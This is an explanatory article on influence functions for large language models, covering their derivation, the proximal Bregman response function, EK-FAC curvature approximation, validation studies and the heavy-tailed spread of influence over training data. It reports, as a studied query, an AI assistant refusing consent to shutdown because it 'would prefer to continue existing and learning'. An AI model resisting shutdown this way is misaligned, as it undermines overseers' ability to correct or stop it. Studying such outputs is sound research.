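# Influence function studies of how large language models generalize

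## What an influence score measures

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to check whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into deep learning as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

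Researchers use influence functions to look for evidence of how a model arrived at an output, which the output alone can leave unclear. In one exchange they studied, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning" and does not consent. Perhaps the model pieced this reply together from stories in its training text. Or perhaps it learned a general notion of a character that wants to survive and applied it to a new situation. A correct answer to a sum is similarly ambiguous, since the model may have seen that sum in training. Sampling more outputs helps little, because both explanations predict much the same outputs.

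The training text offers another kind of evidence. If the model splices passages together, the passages that contribute most to a reply should contain nearly the same thoughts as the reply, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*. Passages that share only a theme with the reply would suggest that the model has learned something more general. Using this evidence requires a definition of what it means for a passage to contribute.

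### The quantities involved

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, for instance to act as an assistant. The models studied are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention part carries information between tokens, and an MLP part processes each token's representation separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence using only the MLP parameters.

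Training works by lowering a loss. For a sequence of tokens $z$, the loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token in turn, so a well-predicted passage has a low loss. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.

A query consists of a prompt and a completion, such as the shutdown question and the assistant's reply. The quantity to explain is $f(\theta)$, the log-probability of the completion's tokens given the prompt. Many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues ran the calculation on pretrained models. Their results therefore concern how the model became able to produce a reply before fine-tuning, and do not explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply over another.

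### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ over $N$ training sequences. Now add a sequence $z_m$ with an adjustable weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is the original problem. Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ adds one copy of the new sequence, with the same weight as any other, and setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ removes an existing copy. As $\epsilon$ varies, the best parameters trace a curve called the response function. An influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at $\epsilon=0$.

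To find the slope of that tangent, Koh and Liang start from the fact that the gradient of the whole objective vanishes at its minimum:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0$$

Call the shift in parameters $\Delta$. For a small shift, the first term is approximately $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star)+\mathbf{H}\Delta$, where $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Since $\theta^\star$ was already a minimum, $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star)$ is zero. In the second term the shift matters only at order $\epsilon^2$, so one can evaluate the gradient at $\theta^\star$. That leaves $\mathbf{H}\Delta+\epsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)\approx 0$, and hence

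$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The chain rule turns a shift in parameters into a change in the completion's log-probability. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ and setting $\epsilon=1/N$ gives the influence score:

$$\text{score}(z_m)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

A positive score means adding the passage would make the completion more probable. The estimated effect of removing it is equal and opposite. Koh and Liang track the loss on a test example instead of a log-probability, so in their convention a helpful training example has a negative influence.

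### A worked example

For example, a model might use one parameter, $\theta$, to summarise four numbers whose mean is 2. Its loss on a number $x$ is half the squared distance between them, $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The mean minimises the average loss, so $\theta^\star=2$, and the second derivative of the average loss is 1 everywhere.

If we add the value 7 to a set of four numbers with mean 2, the gradient of its loss at $\theta=2$ is $2-7=-5$, and the formula predicts a shift of $\Delta\approx-\tfrac14\cdot1\cdot(-5)=1.25$. The actual shift is 1.0, because the mean of the five numbers is 3. The formula overestimates the shift because it uses the linear approximation $5\epsilon$, while the exact response is $5\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. The error is large here because $\epsilon=\tfrac14$. With 100 numbers of mean 2, the predicted shift is 0.05 and the true one is about 0.0495.

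We can add a query to this example, the value 4. Let $f(\theta)=-\tfrac12(4-\theta)^2$, which up to a constant is the log-probability of 4 under a bell curve of unit variance centred on $\theta$. Its gradient at 2 is 2. With 100 numbers, the score of the added 7 is therefore $2\times0.05=0.10$, and the true change in $f$ is about 0.098. The 7 makes the 4 more probable because both lie above the centre, so moving the centre towards 7 also moves it towards 4.

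The Hessian matters little in a model with one parameter, but with many parameters it makes an influence score differ from a plain comparison of two gradients. The inverse Hessian shrinks a new example's effect in directions where a small parameter change would raise the loss on many other training examples. The same gradient produces a larger shift in directions that those examples constrain less. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. They show the difference on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, while the full formula marked many of those 7s as harmful.

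### Where the derivation fails

The direct way to check a score is to delete one example, retrain the model and measure the difference, which is called leave-one-out retraining. This takes one training run per example, so it is feasible for small models but not for large language models. Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched those measured by retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits, a model that satisfies the assumptions of the derivation. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation was still 0.86 on the 100 most influential examples.

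The derivation makes two assumptions that fail for larger networks. It assumes a single best setting of the parameters, but a network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good ones. The loss is then flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. The derivation also assumes that $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star)$ is zero, but in practice developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the Hessian has an inverse.

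Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters. On a small dataset of flower measurements, they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a tiny network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the problem better behaved, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. It fell to 0.508 without weight decay. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. They also computed scores for two test images with a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and found correlations below 0.15.

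The ImageNet result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks, for a reason Basu and colleagues give. They retrained by continuing from the trained parameters for two more passes over the data. When they did the same with no image removed, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. They doubted whether leave-one-out retraining could give a reliable ground truth at that scale.

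### The proximal Bregman response function

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the mismatch into five components. Two are errors, one from approximating a curved response with a straight line and the other from inexactly solving the linear system used in place of inverting the matrix. The other three are differences between retraining and what the formula estimates. Retraining from scratch may end at another of the many good parameter settings, while the formula describes a small move from the current one. Damping penalizes any movement of the parameters. Retraining from where training left off also continues the unfinished training, whether or not an example is removed. In the neural networks they tested, these three differences contributed more to the mismatch than the two errors. In a small transformer trained on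 news text, unfinished training contributed most.

They therefore wrote down the problem to which the damped formula is the natural approximation, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In the version for adding a sequence, with $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the model's outputs on training input $x_i$, it reads

$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathcal{L}_i}\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

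The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on its training data. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved by taking the loss as a function of the outputs and subtracting its tangent at the present outputs. For squared loss, it is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For a language model, the term amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the real next tokens. The middle term rewards better prediction of the added sequence, and the last penalises changes to the parameters, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of that penalty.

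Both penalties are non-negative and equal zero at $\theta^s$, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. So at $\epsilon=0$ the present parameters are the solution by construction, however early training stopped. The derivation above then goes through, with one change:

$$\text{score}(z_m)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$$

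Here $\mathbf{G}$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the curvature obtained by treating the outputs as linear in the parameters. It has no negative curvature, so the inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this different object, which is correct for the slope at $\epsilon=0$. Grosse and colleagues use this version and estimate $\mathbf{G}$ with EK-FAC, an approximation that can be inverted with little compute.

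Suppose training on the 100 numbers had stopped with the parameter at 1.5, short of their mean of 2. Adding the 7 and training to the end would move the parameter to 2.0495, a shift of 0.5495, but 0.5 of that comes from finishing the training and would have happened without the 7. With no damping, the PBRF moves from 1.5 to about 1.5545, a shift of 0.0545, and the formula predicts 0.055. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 shrinks both the PBRF's shift and the formula's prediction by about 9%.

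Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They removed random training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and correlated the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with the change under each definition of the target:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
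| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These are Pearson correlations. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower in some cases, down to 0.52 for LeNet. Random examples are also a hard test, because most have very little effect to predict. Basu and colleagues had already found that correlations fell when they moved from top-scoring examples to middle-scoring ones. Even so, the two retraining columns have opposite signs for four of the five networks, so it is difficult to treat either as the ground truth that influence functions fail to match.

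*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Grosse among its authors, attributes much of the trouble to noise. Two training runs on identical data give different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the range of likely outcomes by much less than the spread between runs, so a single pair of runs reveals almost nothing about that example's effect. The paper describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". It also derives the influence formula without assuming a unique minimum, as the limit of differentiating through every step of a long training run. The proof still requires training to settle into a local minimum, and the formula omits any part of the response that lies in flat directions. In a small regression on the strength of concrete,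 the formula's results and those from differentiating through training reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, but pretraining of a large language model normally stops well short of that point.

### What a local estimate leaves out

The PBRF gives influence functions a well-defined but deliberately limited target. It describes a small adjustment to a trained model that leaves its outputs nearly unchanged. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss training events in which a network builds a complex new circuit or reorganises its internal representations. They tested their estimates against the PBRF but did not establish how well the PBRF captures the learning they care about.

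The formula also uses only the model's state at the end of training. A passage that the finished model predicts almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero, and so a score close to zero, even if it greatly affected the model's development early in training.

The score of a single passage can also miss the effect of a group. If a thousand documents state the same fact, removing any one changes next to nothing, though removing them all might erase the fact from the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which tests influence functions by retraining small language models, lists such group effects among the reasons to question leave-one-out as a target. Adding up single scores only partly solves the problem. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data, the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply.

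### Reading a score

A score is a change in the natural logarithm of the whole completion's probability, so a passage with score $s$ multiplies that probability by $e^s$. A score of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7. Small scores are close to the proportional change, so a score of 0.01 means the passage makes the completion about 1% more probable. A negative score means the passage makes the completion less probable. Grosse and colleagues looked mainly at positive scores.

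"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" includes a query in which an assistant refuses a proposed bargain between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules. For the 52 billion parameter model, the most influential passage found discusses how to design the objectives of a cleaning robot and scores 0.126. Since $e^{0.126}\approx1.134$, one more copy of that passage in the training data would make the whole refusal about 13% more probable. For the 810 million parameter model, the top passage scored 0.681, so one more copy would nearly double the probability.

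Both figures are relative to a very small starting probability, because the refusal is nearly a hundred words long and any exact wording of that length is extremely improbable. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, a score of 0.126 would make each token only about 0.13% more probable. Ten extra copies of the robot passage would score 1.26 and make the refusal three and a half times as probable, but only if the effect stays linear that far from the trained model.

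## How influence was computed for models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four transformer language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic built these models for research, separately from its commercial assistant, Claude. Each training sequence was 512 tokens long, about a page of a paperback.

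The queries were deliberately varied. Some complete a simple factual sentence, for example by adding "the Consumer Price Index" to "Inflation is often measured using". Others continue a famous quotation, solve a school arithmetic problem or translate between English and Mandarin. The programming queries use standard algorithms with variable names that don't indicate what the code does. The role-play queries, including the shutdown exchange, come from conversations with an AI assistant.

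The model behind that assistant was larger than all four models studied. Influential passages differed greatly between model sizes, so Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant's model.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" computes influence only for the MLP parameters, for simplicity. These make up most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. However, leaving out the attention parameters and token embeddings probably misses some influence.

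### The two expensive steps

The damped formula multiplies three things: the gradient of the query, the inverse of the curvature matrix, and the gradient of a training sequence. The order of multiplication matters for cost. Grosse and colleagues first combine the two parts that do not depend on the training sequence:

$$\mathbf{v}_q=(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla f(\theta^s)$$

They compute this vector once per query. Scoring a training sequence then takes only its gradient and a dot product with $\mathbf{v}_q$.

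Both parts are hard to compute at this scale. $\mathbf{G}$ has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries and is far too large to store or invert. Searching the training data requires computing a separate gradient for every sequence searched.

The usual way around the first problem was LiSSA, an iterative method that approximates $\mathbf{v}_q$ without writing out $\mathbf{G}$. It uses a matrix version of the series $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$. For $a=0.5$, ten terms give 1.998, close to the correct value of 2. For $a=0.01$, a hundred terms give only about 63, when the correct value is 100. LiSSA therefore converges slowly in directions where the loss has little curvature, and large networks have many such directions. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, and the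 whole procedure must be repeated for every query.

### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

EK-FAC replaces $\mathbf{G}$ with a simpler matrix that researchers fit once per model and can then invert with little compute for any query. To fit it, they run real text through the model, sample a next token at each position from the model's own predictions, and compute the gradient of the log-probability of those samples. The average products of pairs of entries in that gradient are the entries of $\mathbf{G}$. Using the real next tokens instead gives the "empirical Fisher" matrix, which Grosse and colleagues avoided because it has less favourable properties. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses the empirical version because the study needs only the ranking of training sentences, not the size of their scores.

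The first simplification is to ignore curvature that links different weight matrices. This leaves one block of $\mathbf{G}$ for each matrix, and each block can be inverted separately. But the blocks are still too big. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

The second simplification comes from an older method, K-FAC. At a single token, the gradient of a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at its output. If those two quantities vary independently, the block factors into two much smaller matrices:

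$$\mathbf{G}_\ell\approx\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ contains the average products of pairs of input activations, and $\mathbf{S}$ contains the average products of pairs of output gradients. The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, $\mathbf{A}$ has 1 million entries and $\mathbf{S}$ has 16 million.

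Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input activation and output gradient are both 2 on half of all tokens and both 0 on the other half. The average square of each is 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as $2\times2=4$. But the weight's gradient is the product of the two, which is 4 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, so the true curvature, its average square, is 8. If instead each quantity were 2 exactly when the other was 0, K-FAC would still estimate 4, but the true curvature would be 0.

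EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. It computes the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ and pairs them to get a set of perpendicular directions for the whole block. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of two eigenvalues, one from each small matrix. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one by projecting the sampled gradients onto it and averaging the squares. For the one weight above, this would give 8. EK-FAC does not correct the directions, so an error remains wherever the true block has principal directions that don't match any such pairing.

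In a transformer, the same weights act on every token, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. The curvature for a 512-token sequence would be 512 times that of one token if the tokens' contributions were unrelated, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. The contributions are probably more alike along directions related to a text's topic than along those related to grammar. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the full summed gradients to measure the curvature along each direction, although they fitted $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ as if tokens were independent.

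Damping and inversion are then simple. Write $\mathbf{Q}$ for the matrix of directions and $\boldsymbol\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of measured curvatures. For each block,

$$\mathbf{v}_q\approx\mathbf{Q}(\boldsymbol\Lambda+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{Q}^\top\nabla f(\theta^s)$$

The method rotates the query's gradient into the new directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer. In a direction of average curvature, this damping increases the divisor by only 10%. In a flat direction, the divisor is $\lambda$, so a flat direction counts at most 11 times as much as an average one.

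Memory was the remaining obstacle, since EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers for the layer with 4 million weights. To fit the 52 billion parameter model, Grosse and colleagues divided $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ into two blocks each and ignored the links between the blocks, which halved the memory these matrices took.

### Searching the training text

Computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues estimate at millions of dollars. A naive search would repeat the computation for every query, so they tried two ways to reduce the cost.

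One way Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation was to filter passages with TF-IDF, a standard text-search technique that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. They used a variant of the BM25 formula that counts each token as present or absent. In a collection of a million passages, a token found in ten of them would have a weight of about 11.5, and one found in half of them about 0.7. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring passages for each query and computed gradients and influence only for those.

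This filter is poorly suited to studying abstract generalisation because it may exclude passages that resemble the query in theme but share few of its words. It also makes comparisons between queries ambiguous, since two queries can have different influential passages merely because the filter selected different candidates.

The alternative, query batching, searches unfiltered text. The gradient of a training sequence does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and its dot product taken with the vectors $\mathbf{v}_q$ of many queries. Holding all those vectors in memory is difficult because each has an entry for every scored parameter. Saving the training gradients to disk would not have helped, because loading them takes longer than computing them again.

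Grosse and colleagues compressed the queries. A query's gradient for one weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens. Multiplying by the inverse curvature can raise the rank, but a rank-32 approximation barely changed the scores on the 52 billion parameter model. For a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank 32 means storing 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory and can share a single scan of the training data. Most of the experiments scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data.

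Later research has returned to storing training gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) projects each training gradient onto a limited set of EK-FAC directions and keeps one bit per direction. It projects the query's gradient the same way but keeps it at full precision. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that low-dimensional projections would work well, because dividing by the curvature makes most directions about equally important.

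### Which tokens carry the influence

A sequence of 512 tokens may owe its score to one sentence. Because its gradient is a sum over tokens, so is its score, and Grosse and colleagues used this to colour each token by its contribution. (The separate blocks of EK-FAC allow a similar split by layer.)

These coloured passages are easy to misread because the colour marks the position from which the model predicts the next token, rather than the token it predicts. If "President George Washington" matters because the model learns to predict "George", the colour falls on "President". A position's contribution also depends on earlier tokens, which affect its activations, and on later tokens, through the gradients that flow back from them. Grosse and colleagues found the colours useful for locating the relevant part of a passage but could learn little from whether a particular token's contribution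 was positive or negative.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" also tests two measures that come closer to estimating the effect of removing a token. One weakens the token as an input, and the other drops it as a prediction target. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple method gave a high score to the word "of" in the most influential passage. The input measure picked out "water", and the output measure picked out "hydrogen". Most of the published examples still use the simple method.

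The token scores also feed a filter on the results. Some high-scoring sequences owed nearly all their influence to a handful of tokens, and these often looked irrelevant to the query. To detect them, Grosse and colleagues took the vector $\mathbf{a}$ of token scores and computed

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_2}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t|a_t|}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, and about 0.04 if 512 tokens share it equally. They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above two thirds. This threshold marks a sequence whose influence is split equally between two tokens (0.71), but not one split equally among three (0.58).

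Unless they note otherwise, Grosse and colleagues present only top passages that passed this filter. They did not know whether the excluded sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real patterns of influence. They adopted the filter because the sequences it removes looked irrelevant, so the relevance of the remaining passages is slightly weaker evidence than it would be for an unfiltered list.

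### Checking the estimates

Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the PBRF, which the damped formula approximates, starting with networks small enough for them to compute it accurately. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two regression datasets and two sets of small images (handwritten digits and items of clothing), and a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. In each case, they picked ten test examples at random. For each one, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. For comparison, they also tested LiSSA and a plain dot product between gradients, which leaves out the curvature.

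EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did on every task, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. EK-FAC was also at least ten times faster over ten test examples, even counting the time to fit its matrices, because LiSSA has to solve a new problem for each example.

The same ranking held for the 810 million parameter language model. The test covered five queries: the shutdown exchange, a plan for making paperclips, a physics question about a bullet, the name of Canada's prime minister, and the sentence about inflation. Grosse and colleagues approximated the PBRF by running many optimisation steps, and they could not be confident that the result was accurate for a large model. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from errors in the reference values rather than from EK-FAC.

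EK-FAC and the dot product also differed in which passages they ranked highest among 100,000 training sequences. For the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top passage was a talk about Spartan warriors that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the assistant's reply, while the dot product's was the transcript of a craft tutorial. This shows that the curvature matters in practice, but counting shared words cannot test whether EK-FAC correctly identifies thematic influence.

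Grosse and colleagues did not compare their influence estimates with the PBRF for the 52 billion parameter model, which produced the most striking examples of abstract influence. They tested the extra division of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ only on the 810 million parameter model, where it slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC. They did not check the estimates for any of the language models against retraining.

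The test has two limits even for the smaller model. A Pearson correlation does not change if every estimate is too large by the same factor, so it supports the ordering of the scores more than their absolute size. The test also used 500 training examples per query, while the study's conclusions depend on the top-ranked examples out of millions.

### Does a better curvature estimate help?

EK-FAC's agreement with LiSSA could mean that both are accurate, or that the remaining errors in the curvature make little difference. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested the second possibility on networks whose exact Hessian was small enough to compute. They trained classifiers on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 more networks on random halves of the data and checked how well the summed influence scores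 ranked the effects of those halves. Averaging over 50 random seeds per half removed much of the noise that makes leave-one-out comparisons unreliable.

More accurate estimates of the curvature gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did best, and the Gauss-Newton matrix was about equal or slightly behind. The block-diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix came next, followed by EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The table shows how much each successive simplification contributed to the total error in the curvature and to the total loss of predictive accuracy, for a network with eight hidden layers trained for 10 or 1,000 epochs (full passes over the data).

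| Simplification | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Accuracy lost, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Accuracy lost, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Remeasuring the eigenvalues was worthwhile in these networks, since skipping this step accounted for 41% to 60% of the curvature error. But the largest curvature errors did not always reduce accuracy the most. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers caused only 8% of the curvature error but nearly half of the lost accuracy.

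The gap between the methods narrowed as training neared convergence and widened in deeper networks. Large language models are deep and their training usually stops before convergence, so both trends suggest that EK-FAC may lose more accuracy on them. But Hong and colleagues did not test transformers and used no damping, so their figures may not apply to these models.

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) improved on EK-FAC's accuracy by combining it with an iterative method like LiSSA. The first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer, and a few hundred more steps reduce its error. The resulting algorithm, ASTRA, beat EK-FAC in almost all of their tests, which included one on GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. To measure the true effects for that test, they fine-tuned 1,000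 copies of GPT-2 on different halves of the data.

ASTRA's rank correlation with retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The biggest gain was for an image network with convolutional layers, with averaged ASTRA scores reaching 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for such layers, so that gap probably overstates its weakness on transformers. Wang and colleagues also found that directions of low curvature, which damping suppresses most, contribute a lot to accuracy, at least on two small image datasets.

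Other evidence is more favourable to the approximations that need less computation. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of models that handle both images and text, compared EK-FAC with exactly computed curvature in small test cases and found cosine similarities of at least 0.997. This comparison checks the matrix calculation but doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues found that correcting the eigenvalues "does not clearly improve attribution" in GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and used plain K-FAC. They compressed and normalised the gradients, then tested whether high-scoring sentences contained the grammar or fact in question. A correction that improves predictions of the effect of retraining may make little difference to that kind of search.

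## How influence is spread over the training data

The probability a model gives a reply could depend mostly on a few training passages, which would suggest something like memorisation, or slightly on every passage. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the research at Anthropic, Grosse (2023) said the team did not know which to expect. The scans found a distribution between these extremes.

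### The shape of the tail

Grosse and colleagues scored more than 5 million unfiltered training sequences for each of eight queries on the 52 billion parameter model, then examined the top 500, or about 0.01%. Of the several standard curves they fitted to these scores, a power law matched best for most queries. In a power law, the number of sequences above a given score falls by the same factor each time the score doubles, so very high scores are much more common than in an exponential tail, where the number falls by the same factor each time the score rises by a fixed amount.

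The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly a power law falls. If the density of scores is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ above a cutoff $x_{\min}$, the share of tail sequences that score above $x$ is

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

The formula printed in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" has $-\alpha$ in place of $-(\alpha-1)$, which does not fit the rest of its analysis. Grosse and colleagues write that the $n$th moment, the average of the scores' $n$th powers, is infinite when $\alpha$ is less than $n+1$. They conclude that the standard deviation is infinite for three queries, with exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. Both statements are correct if $\alpha$ is the exponent of the density, but under the printed formula all three standard deviations would be finite. The calculations below therefore use the density convention. (An infinite standard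 deviation is a property of the fitted curve. For real scores, it means that the measured spread tends to keep growing as the scan gets longer.)

The exponent for the shutdown exchange is 2.28. The curve predicts that, of the 500 sequences above the cutoff, $500\times2^{-1.28}\approx206$ score more than twice the cutoff, about 26 more than ten times, and one or two more than a hundred times. An exponential tail with the same 206 sequences above twice the cutoff would probably have none above ten times the cutoff.

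Grosse and colleagues tested how well the power law fits each query by measuring the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves and comparing it with the gaps in samples simulated from the fitted curve. The test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries. One was "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", so its fitted exponent of 2.57 describes its tail poorly.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found power-law tails in two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They also scored 5 million passages of 512 tokens and fitted the top 500, but reported the slope of log score against log rank. Their average slopes ran from −0.32 to −0.38. A slope of $-s$ corresponds to a density exponent of $1+1/s$, which gives about 3.6 to 4.1. At an exponent of 3.8, fewer than one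 of the 500 passages would be expected to score at least ten times the cutoff, compared with 26 for the shutdown exchange. The top few passages can therefore matter much more in one power-law tail than in another.

### How much the top sequences carry

For the 22 billion parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If every sequence contributed equally, they would account for 1%. But 1% of the 5 million sequences is 50,000, so even the 52% came from a very large group of passages.

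Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it leaves out negative scores. Suppose 100 passages each score 0.1, and a million others score 0.0001 or −0.0001 at random. The million scores nearly cancel out, so the 100 passages account for almost all the net influence. But if we count only positive scores, the 100 passages add up to 10 and the others to about 50, so the 100 appear to account for only about a sixth of the influence. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is for this reason, and know of no good way to correct them.

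A few scoring errors at the top of a ranking can make influence look more concentrated than it is. In Ruis and colleagues' data, a question about the slope of a line through two points had the steepest tail. Its top-ranked document was a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse, which had no apparent connection to the question.

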